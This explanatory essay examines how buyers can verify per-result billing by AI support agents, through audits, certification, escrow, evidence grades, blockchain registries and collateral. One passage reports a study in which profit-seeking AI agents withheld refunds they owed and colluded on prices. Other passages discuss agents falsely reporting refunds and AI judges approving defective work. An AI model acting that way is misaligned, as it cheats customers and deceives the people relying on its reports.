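Television networks and websites charge for advertising according to how many people see it, and advertisers can't count the viewers themselves. In the US, the Media Rating Council, a not-for-profit body set up in 1963 at the request of Congress, audits the companies that do the counting.

A measurement company that wants accreditation from the Media Rating Council discloses its methods, and the Council reviews them for gaps. An accounting firm then tests how the company collects data, filters out fake traffic and calculates its figures. A committee of Council members votes on the result, and then the whole membership votes. The company has to pass a new audit every year. Companies that only supply measurements, such as Nielsen, can't be members, according to Barrett Media's *What Is the Media Rating Council, and Why Does it Exist?*.

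The audited company pays, as in Gujarat's old system, and PPC Land reports that the cost can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But under the Media Rating Council's *Engagement of Independent CPAs* (2008), only the Council can choose and hire the accounting firm, so the company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

Facebook's video statistics show why advertisers want outside checks. In 2016 Facebook admitted that it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. It had divided the total viewing time by the number of views that lasted at least three seconds, so the count left out everyone who scrolled past sooner. If five people watch for one second and five watch for 19 seconds, the true average is 10 seconds, but this method gives 20. Facebook said the error hadn't affected its bills, but the figure could still influence what advertisers bought, much as a support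 agent's advertised resolution rate can.

Accreditation doesn't prevent errors either. NextTV's *Media Rating Council Says Comscore Local and National TV Services Being Audited* reports that the Media Rating Council confirmed Nielsen had undercounted television viewing during the pandemic. Nielsen lost its accreditation. TV Technology's *Nielsen Regains MRC Accreditation for National TV Audience Measurement Service* reports that the Council later hired independent auditors to review Nielsen's repairs, and that Nielsen regained accreditation for its national ratings but not, at that point, for its local ones.

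The Council also distinguishes between measuring something independently and recalculating someone else's data. In an email published in Adalytics' *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council*, a Council official said the Council doesn't consider it "direct independent measurement" when outside firms report on some of Google's video adverts using data they receive from Google. Similarly, an auditor who adds up the figures in a support vendor's export has checked little beyond the vendor's arithmetic.

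The system has two weaknesses that a similar system for AI agents would probably share. The Media Rating Council's *Audit and Accreditation Process* keeps audit reports confidential to the Council's members, the accounting firm and the audited company. Accreditation is also voluntary, and *Asserting Measurement Integrity in the Age of Digital Accountability*, from the advertising trade group IAB, asks whether some companies stay out because they fear exposing their deficiencies.

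A shared body could make checking much cheaper for small buyers. Suppose 500 shops use the same support vendor and split the cost of checking equally. Checking a random sample of 400 results from across the shops, at $3 each, would cost each shop $2.40, while one shop checking 400 of its own results would pay $1,200. The shops could use the shared sample to estimate the vendor's overall error rate, but they might miss a problem at a single shop with unusual customers. They would also have to let the checker see the payment records for the sampled cases.

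### What exists for AI agents in late 2026

The main certification scheme is AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It covers more than 50 controls against risks such as data leaks and unauthorised actions. A certificate lasts a year, and AIUC tests the agent at least every three months. The firms offering audits include Schellman, the first AIUC accredited, and BSI, the British standards company. Sensiba has provisional accreditation, which becomes full once it completes an audit under observation.

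Intercom announced that it had earned the AIUC-1 certificate and that AIUC recognises it as a "founding technical contributor" to the standard. Intercom presents the certificate as independent validation that its AI is safe. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* describes tests for invented answers and unsafe actions, which might catch an agent that falsely reports a refund, but it lists no check of how many resolutions the vendor bills for.

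Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor chooses both its auditor and which agent to certify. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because accidents would cost them money. That may work for data leaks, but 99-cent overcharges are unlikely to lead to insurance claims.

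Auditors who certify how a company manages AI, under the standard ISO/IEC 42001, are checked more independently. ISO/IEC (2025) sets requirements for the firms that do these audits. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* describes how ANAB, an American accreditation body, visited Schellman's office and examined its procedures. This check is still much weaker than repeating a fifth of an auditor's measurements without warning, and the standard covers management systems rather than invoices.

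Accountants also have to decide when a vendor can record per-result fees as revenue. Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* explains that one common treatment requires a definition of success specific enough for both sides to tell when the vendor has earned its fee. The contract might require an agreed validation method, or a period in which nobody reverses or challenges the result. In one of Deloitte's examples, a vendor sells 250,000 automated refunds at $20 each. The steps listed for a successful case include triggering the refund and sending the customer a confirmation, but not the customer receiving the money.

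A financial auditor who tests this revenue works mainly for the vendor's investors and looks for errors large enough to mislead them. If the vendor has $400 million in revenue, overcharging 1,000 shops by $1,000 each adds up to only 0.25% of it. The auditor could also approve charges for silent customers, because the contracts allow those charges.

No firm appears to offer independent audits of AI agents' per-result invoices as a standard service. The closest products serve the company sending the bill, such as one from a billing software company described in PYMNTS's *Chargebee Launches AI Agents That Help Audit Contracts and Collect Cash* (2026). Parhar (2026), in *Outcome-Based Pricing*, argues that buyers will want a neutral source of proof because "every invoice becomes a claim". Parhar is an executive at Entrust, which sells digital identity products, so he has a commercial interest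 in that prediction. A buyer can still hire an accounting firm to test a sample of charges, but the buyer has to write the firm's instructions and negotiate access to the vendor's records.

A government requirement for outside audits wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The White House's September agreement with AI companies calls for independent assessments of their safety controls, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence means. Her firm sells such assessments, but the gap is real. A contract that promises only "independent verification" would have the same gap.

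### Could a public authority do it?

Medicare checks its own AI contractors, but a shop has no public authority behind it. A regulator could demand and compare records from every vendor, but it would need people to review the findings.

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce a backlog instead of deterring violations. As an invented example, suppose a regulator's staff can review 1,000 flagged charges a month, and its software flags 500 false charges and 500 honest ones. The staff can review every flagged charge and find all 500 false ones. If a more sensitive program flags 800 false charges and 7,200 honest ones, and the staff pick 1,000 of these at random, they will find only about 100 false charges.

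### Checkers who side with the vendor

A vendor and a checker can both profit from a false report if

$$G > p\,L$$

where $G$ is what the vendor gains from it, $p$ is the chance that someone catches the checker, and $L$ is what the checker then loses. This leaves out any penalty on the vendor. Suppose a vendor bills 500 shops $10,000 a month each and pads the bills by 5%, for a gain of $250,000. If one firm checks all the bills, has a 20% chance of getting caught and would lose future profits of $1 million, its expected loss is $200,000. Any bribe between those two amounts would leave both better off.

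If ten firms of that size each check 50 randomly assigned shops, a false report from one of them is worth only $25,000 to the vendor, far less than the firm would want as a bribe. A checker may also favor the vendor without being paid cash, because it expects consulting work from the vendor or helped design the system it is checking. The contract should require it to disclose such ties.

An honest checker can also favour the vendor if its software runs on the same AI model as the agent. AI judges can be biased towards their own model family, but a more basic problem is that the two programs may make the same mistakes, such as taking "accepted" to mean that a refund has gone through. Two checks that each miss 20% of false claims will together miss only 4% if their errors are unrelated, but still 20% if they fail on the same cases.

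The checker might also depend on the vendor commercially. OpenAI sells its models to other software companies and reportedly charges some customers per result. A checking firm that relied on those models would be buying its main tool from a company whose bills it might have to challenge.

### Buyers who say the agent failed

If the shop makes the final decision on each result, it saves 99 cents every time it rejects a genuine one. It could mark solved tickets as unsolved, or have staff step in after every good answer, the abuse that Intercom's rule is meant to prevent. The temptation is greater when the vendor earns a share of the buyer's extra revenue, as Salesforce's chief executive would like. The buyer keeps the accounts, so it can understate the revenue and pay less, which is the problem Townsend originally described.

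A buyer's own AI agent might do something similar without being told to. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports on a study in which AI agents ran a simulated vending machine business for a year to maximise profit. Nobody told the agents to act illegally or unethically, or told them not to. They withheld refunds they owed customers and colluded on prices. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who led the study, said this "was not an accident". A shop that tells an agent to review invoices and reduce costs gives it a similar goal.

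The audit formula can also discourage buyers from wrongly rejecting results. If the shop pays the same $9 penalty for each $1 result it wrongly rejects, an outside reviewer would need to examine a random 10% of the rejections. The reviewer should also sample conversations the vendor didn't bill for, and credit the vendor for any that met the definition. A deadline for challenges protects the vendor from disputes about year-old cases.

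An honest vendor also needs evidence that the buyer can't alter. Fortune (2026) published a proposal for a task reference, a code unique to each job that would appear in every participating company's records without revealing the customer's name or account number. For the cracked kettle, the vendor, the shop and the payment company would all store the same code. If the shop blocked the refund, the vendor could show that its agent had sent the right instruction. The code wouldn't prove that the agent then told the customer the truth, so the checker would still need the transcript.

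For contracts large enough to justify an outside checker, the two sides could combine the methods used in Gujarat and by the Media Rating Council. Each would pay half of a flat fee into a fund, and a program would pick the checker at random from a list they had both approved. Neither could dismiss the checker before the contract ended, and another firm would repeat some of the first checker's work. An honest vendor might be able to charge more if buyers could trust its count. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy were paid more, even though many plants were paying for false readings.

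## Can payment be held until the result is proved?

The buyer can hold payment until the result is proved if a program can look up the result, for example a refund in the payment company's records. When only a person can judge the result, holding payment still helps the buyer, but someone has to decide when to release it, and making that decision may cost more than the result is worth.

Whether payment comes before or after the work determines who loses when something fails. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a review of payment systems for AI agents, tested this with x402, a standard that lets software pay for individual web requests. When the service did the work before collecting payment, two staged failures left it unpaid for finished work. Collecting payment first prevented this, but then in two cases the buyer paid and got nothing. Escrow is meant to prevent both outcomes by having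 a third party or a program hold the money until agreed conditions are met.

### Escrow, step by step

For the kettle refund, it could work like this:

1. The shop and the vendor write down what counts as success: within 14 days of the customer's message, the payment company's records show a settled $40 refund to her card.
2. The shop puts the 99-cent fee into escrow. In practice it would deposit a month's fees at once.
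3. The agent issues the refund and submits evidence, such as the payment's reference number.
4. An evaluator compares the evidence with the written condition. The evaluator can be a person, an AI judge or a simple program that queries the payment company.
5. If the evaluator approves, the vendor receives the 99 cents. If the evaluator rejects the claim or the deadline passes, the money goes back to the shop.

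A bank could hold the money, but most recent designs use a smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain, so no single company can rewrite it. The smart contract pays out according to its code and can read other entries on the same blockchain. It can't read a card statement or a shop's database, so somebody has to supply that information, and the payment is only as reliable as what they supply.

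The delay itself costs the vendor little. If a vendor claims 7,000 refunds in a month, for $6,930 in fees, and each fee stays in escrow for two weeks, the wait costs the vendor about $27 at 10% annual interest.

### What each kind of evidence proves

*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a "Verify-then-Pay" system that collects several kinds of technical evidence while the agent works and releases the money only if the evidence meets conditions set in advance. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) describes a design that sorts evidence into grades and lets the two sides choose the lowest grade they will accept. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan work for the company that is building RAILS.

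| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log | Who wrote the entries, and that nobody has changed them since | Whether the entries were true |
| Hardware attestation | A particular program ran on a protected processor | Whether the program did the right thing |
| Cryptographic proof of computation | A stated calculation produced this output | Whether that calculation moved any money |
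| Signed web-session record | A website sent this response | Whether "accepted" led to a payment |
| Re-execution | Another computer gets the same output | Everything, since repeating the refund would pay the customer twice |

Hardware attestation relies on processors with a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program it loads and signs that fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This could help a shop check whether its vendor has quietly switched to a cheaper model. But if the agent's software wrongly treats "accepted" as "paid", it will still pass, because attestation checks which program ran, not whether the program is correct.

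A cryptographic proof lets anyone check the output of a calculation without repeating it, and in some versions without seeing its private inputs. Sun and colleagues use sorting as an example. A proof can establish that a list is in order and contains exactly the items the buyer supplied, which is all the buyer wanted. A proof could also establish that a certain language model wrote "I've refunded your $40", but it would be valid even if no money had moved.

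Signed web-session records come closest to what the shop needs. TessPay uses TLSNotary, which lets an agent prove what a website sent it over an encrypted connection. A record of the payment company's reply on Monday proves only that the company accepted the refund instruction, but a record of the refund's status two weeks later could prove that the payment settled. This proof mainly helps the vendor, because a shop could otherwise deny that a genuine refund had gone through. The shop can already check the status in its own payment account.

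None of this evidence comes from the customer. If she asked how to descale her kettle, all of the evidence could confirm that the agent sent her an answer, but not that the answer worked.

RAILS has six grades of evidence. The lowest is the agent's own report, followed by a report signed with the agent's key. A statement signed by a witness and a receipt from an independent system rank above those, and RAILS doesn't rank the two against each other. Hardware attestation is next, and cryptographic proof is at the top. The grades reflect how much a buyer has to trust the source, not how much the evidence shows about the result. For example, a payment company's receipt shows that money moved, but it ranks below an attestation, which shows only that a program ran. A shop that insisted on attestation to be safe would therefore exclude the receipt, which is its best evidence.

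### How far the designs have been tested

Goenka and colleagues report no experiments with TessPay. They reason through four attacks, such as a user who fakes a deposit and an agent that tries to withdraw money without proof, and describe two imagined uses. They acknowledge that yes-or-no proofs might miss partial failures, and leave judging the quality of the work to future research. TessPay's checks get stricter as payments get larger. Below $10, it may accept a simple receipt, so a 99-cent support result would get the lightest check. It requires full evidence from $10, and several witnesses or extra hardware evidence above $1,000.

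De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested RAILS on 180 invented cases, with nine AI models as judges. When the only evidence was the agent's own report, the judges accepted between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. The test included pairs of reports with the same wording, one about good work and one about defective work, and no judge accepted the report about good work more often than the other. The four judges that accepted no defective work accepted only 42% to 50% of the legitimate work.

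With RAILS, no defective work got through, whichever model judged it. This follows from its rule of discarding any verdict that rests on evidence below the agreed grade. An honest agent with the same weak evidence wouldn't be paid either. In a separate simulation of jobs worth $1 to $100,000, no jobs went through when all of them required hardware attestation. Allowing weaker signed evidence for small jobs raised the share to 40.7%.

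The tests give good reason to demand better evidence than an agent's word, but they can't show how RAILS would perform with real payments, where evidence may be missing or ambiguous. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan also acknowledge that some work is too subjective for their system, that a $5 job can't justify six checkers, and that the system adds little when the buyer can check a result cheaply.

### How a working escrow can pay for bad work

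Sun and colleagues assessed 12 existing systems and standards, some of which only handle payments or identities. None fully guaranteed that the buyer would pay only for acceptable work. Seven guaranteed it under extra assumptions, such as an honest evaluator, and five didn't guarantee it at all.

They also ran the escrow program from ERC-8183, a draft standard for paid jobs on the Ethereum blockchain. The buyer picks the evaluator, who doesn't have to put up a deposit. The jobs were to compute the fingerprint of a document, which a program can check exactly:

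| How the escrow decides | Bad work paid | Good work paid |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts whatever the named evaluator decides | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program recomputes the fingerprint, but only the evaluator can run it | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The worker can run the same program | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The researchers constructed these cases to expose weaknesses, so the counts aren't failure rates. They show that if the evaluator can prevent an accurate check from running, the check protects only the buyer. Under ERC-8183, the buyer can reclaim the money after the deadline, so an evaluator who never answers leaves the worker unpaid. A vendor should insist on being able to start the check itself, well before the deadline.

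Strict automatic checks can also reject good work over its format. In 64 attempts at similar jobs, eight AI models got the right fingerprint every time, but nine of the final answers broke the formatting rules. A simple clean-up program recovered all nine.

Sun and colleagues also used 14 AI models as evaluators. The models judged 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness, and the escrow carried out every decision it received. Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 of the 72 answers that people had rated poorly and withheld approval from 19 of the 48 they had rated well. GLM-5.3 gave no usable decision on 39 answers, nearly always because it ran out of its text allowance. In those cases, the buyer got a refund at the deadline.

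More judges don't necessarily help. A panel of two models that both had to agree approved 17 of the poor answers. With a third model and a majority vote, the number rose to 34. With all three required to agree, it fell to 13, but the panel also withheld payment for more good answers. Even when each judge is right more often than not, shared mistakes limit the benefit of a larger panel. If $n$ judges have errors with a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

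$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

### Public registries of agents

A buyer dealing with an unknown agent might want to see its record before putting money into escrow. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard defines three public registries for this. One gives each agent an identity, and another collects reviews from clients. The third, the validation registry, is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work, done by re-running the work, by cryptographic proof or by secure hardware. Checkers who re-run the work would put down a deposit that they could lose.

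Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every registration and review on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to May 13:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
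| Rated agents with no valid reviews after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The flags are based on patterns of behaviour, so some of these reviewers may be genuine. But when a fake review costs less than six cents, a high rating is poor evidence that an agent deserves to be paid.

The reviews also rarely identify the work they describe. Sun and colleagues read 219 review documents for early Ethereum agents and found no job number in any of the fields they searched. In a separate test on their own computers, they submitted eight records meant to link an agent's work to a payment. The registry accepted all eight, although seven had missing or inconsistent links. The registry only controls who may write to it and how it stores the data, so a buyer's own software has to check the links. When the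 researchers added such a check, it accepted only the consistent record.

Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed launch of the validation registry on any blockchain where real money moves. Quicknode (2026), a blockchain services company, had listed it as "mainnet pending" in April, and it doesn't seem to have launched since. When 0G Labs (2026) announced in July that the standard was live on its own blockchain, it named only the identity and reputation registries.

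The registries have grown a lot, but the reviews are still weak. In early December, *Where anyone was rated*, from the tracking site ASPERN, counted 2.36 million registrations across many blockchains. Ten addresses had written 34% of the 912,753 ratings, and 92% of rated agents had exactly one reviewer. These figures are approximate because ASPERN's totals have changed sharply in recent months.

*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a registry that would test what agents claim they can do. That might help a shop choose an agent, but it wouldn't show whether a particular customer got her $40.

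### What a dispute costs

Some designs pay by default and check only if somebody objects. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, a developer describes such a system, AgentChain, for computing jobs. The buyer puts the fee into escrow, and the worker locks up collateral, meaning money it forfeits if it loses a dispute. Anyone can challenge the result for a limited time. The two sides then compare their calculations in rounds, each of which narrows the disagreement to an eighth of the remaining steps, until only one step is left for the program to check. For a calculation of four billion steps, this takes

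$$\log_8(4 \times 10^9) \approx 10.6$$

or 11 rounds. The loser forfeits its money to the winner. The method works because both sides can repeat the same calculation. They can't do that for a disagreement about whether a customer was satisfied.

When a dispute needs judgment, evaluators can put up a deposit, or stake, that they lose if they approve bad work. Suppose a dishonest vendor gains $g$ from a false approval, it needs $t$ evaluators to agree, and each one who votes falsely has a chance $q$ of losing the stake. Sun and colleagues show that bribing them stops paying once each stake exceeds

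$$\frac{g}{tq}$$

If the gain is $1 and a single evaluator has a 10% chance of being penalized, the stake has to be more than $10. If three evaluators must agree, each needs to stake about $3.33, so the total is the same. Each job needs a separate stake, so 10,000 open $1 claims would require $100,000. For subjective work, there may be no way to prove that an evaluator voted falsely, in which case the chance of a penalty, $q$, is close to zero and no realistic stake is enough.

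Human arbitration is also expensive for small claims. Three arbitrators at $3 each would cost $9 to resolve a dispute over a 99-cent charge. Arbitrating once a month over the results of an audit sample would be much cheaper.

Blockchain fees can be low enough for such payments. If a job needs three simple entries, for the deposit, the evidence and the decision, the costs that Xiong and colleagues measured suggest total fees of roughly 17 cents on Ethereum, about a sixth of the vendor's 99 cents, and under one cent on Base.

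### Collateral and insurance

Holding the fee in escrow protects only the fee. The agent earns 99 cents for handling the kettle refund, but it controls $40 of the shop's money, which it might send to the wrong person. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that adds collateral and insurance to jobs where the agent handles the buyer's money.

In their example, an agent exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the insurer charges the buyer 20 cents, and the agent's provider puts up $1 of collateral. If the $10 disappears and the policy covers the whole loss, the provider forfeits its $1 and the insurer pays the other $9. In their simulation, the insurer sets the premium at

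$$p\,(1-c)\,M\,(1+\lambda)$$

where $M$ is the money at risk, $p$ the estimated chance of losing it, $c$ the share that collateral covers, and $\lambda$ the insurer's margin. For a $40 refund with a 1% chance of loss, no collateral and a 25% margin, the premium is 50 cents, about half of the vendor's fee.

Full collateral would eliminate the premium, but the vendor would have to lock up $40 for each refund. With 7,000 refunds a month and a two-week wait, it would have about $131,000 locked up at any time to earn $6,930 a month. One smaller deposit covering all the refunds would be far cheaper, since few are likely to fail at once. However, a faulty software update could make hundreds fail on the same day.

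Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs without trying to match real failure rates. They also assumed that everyone learns the true outcome after each job. An insurer of support agents couldn't assume that, so it would need the same evidence as the escrow before paying a claim.

### Which results can release payment automatically

Automatic release suits results that a program can test against a record the agent can't alter. A refund qualifies once the payment company's records show that it has settled and the period in which the bank could return it has passed. A software repair qualifies if it passes tests that the buyer wrote and the agent couldn't edit. Tests don't cover everything, so the buyer might release most of the fee when the repair passes and the rest after a month without faults. If the agent's task was to make a payment on a blockchain, the smart contract can read the entry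 directly.

Escrow for each result doesn't suit a complaint, a piece of advice or a contract draft, because a program can confirm that something arrived but can't reliably tell whether it was good. It also doesn't suit a refused refund when the decision depends on judgment, such as whether the customer broke the product herself. A holdback and a random sample are more practical for this work.

A shop with a continuing contract can hold payment without a blockchain by agreeing with the vendor that a refund becomes billable only when it matches the payment records two weeks later. A smart contract is more useful when two companies' agents deal with each other only once, a program can check the result, and neither company would find it worthwhile to sue the other.
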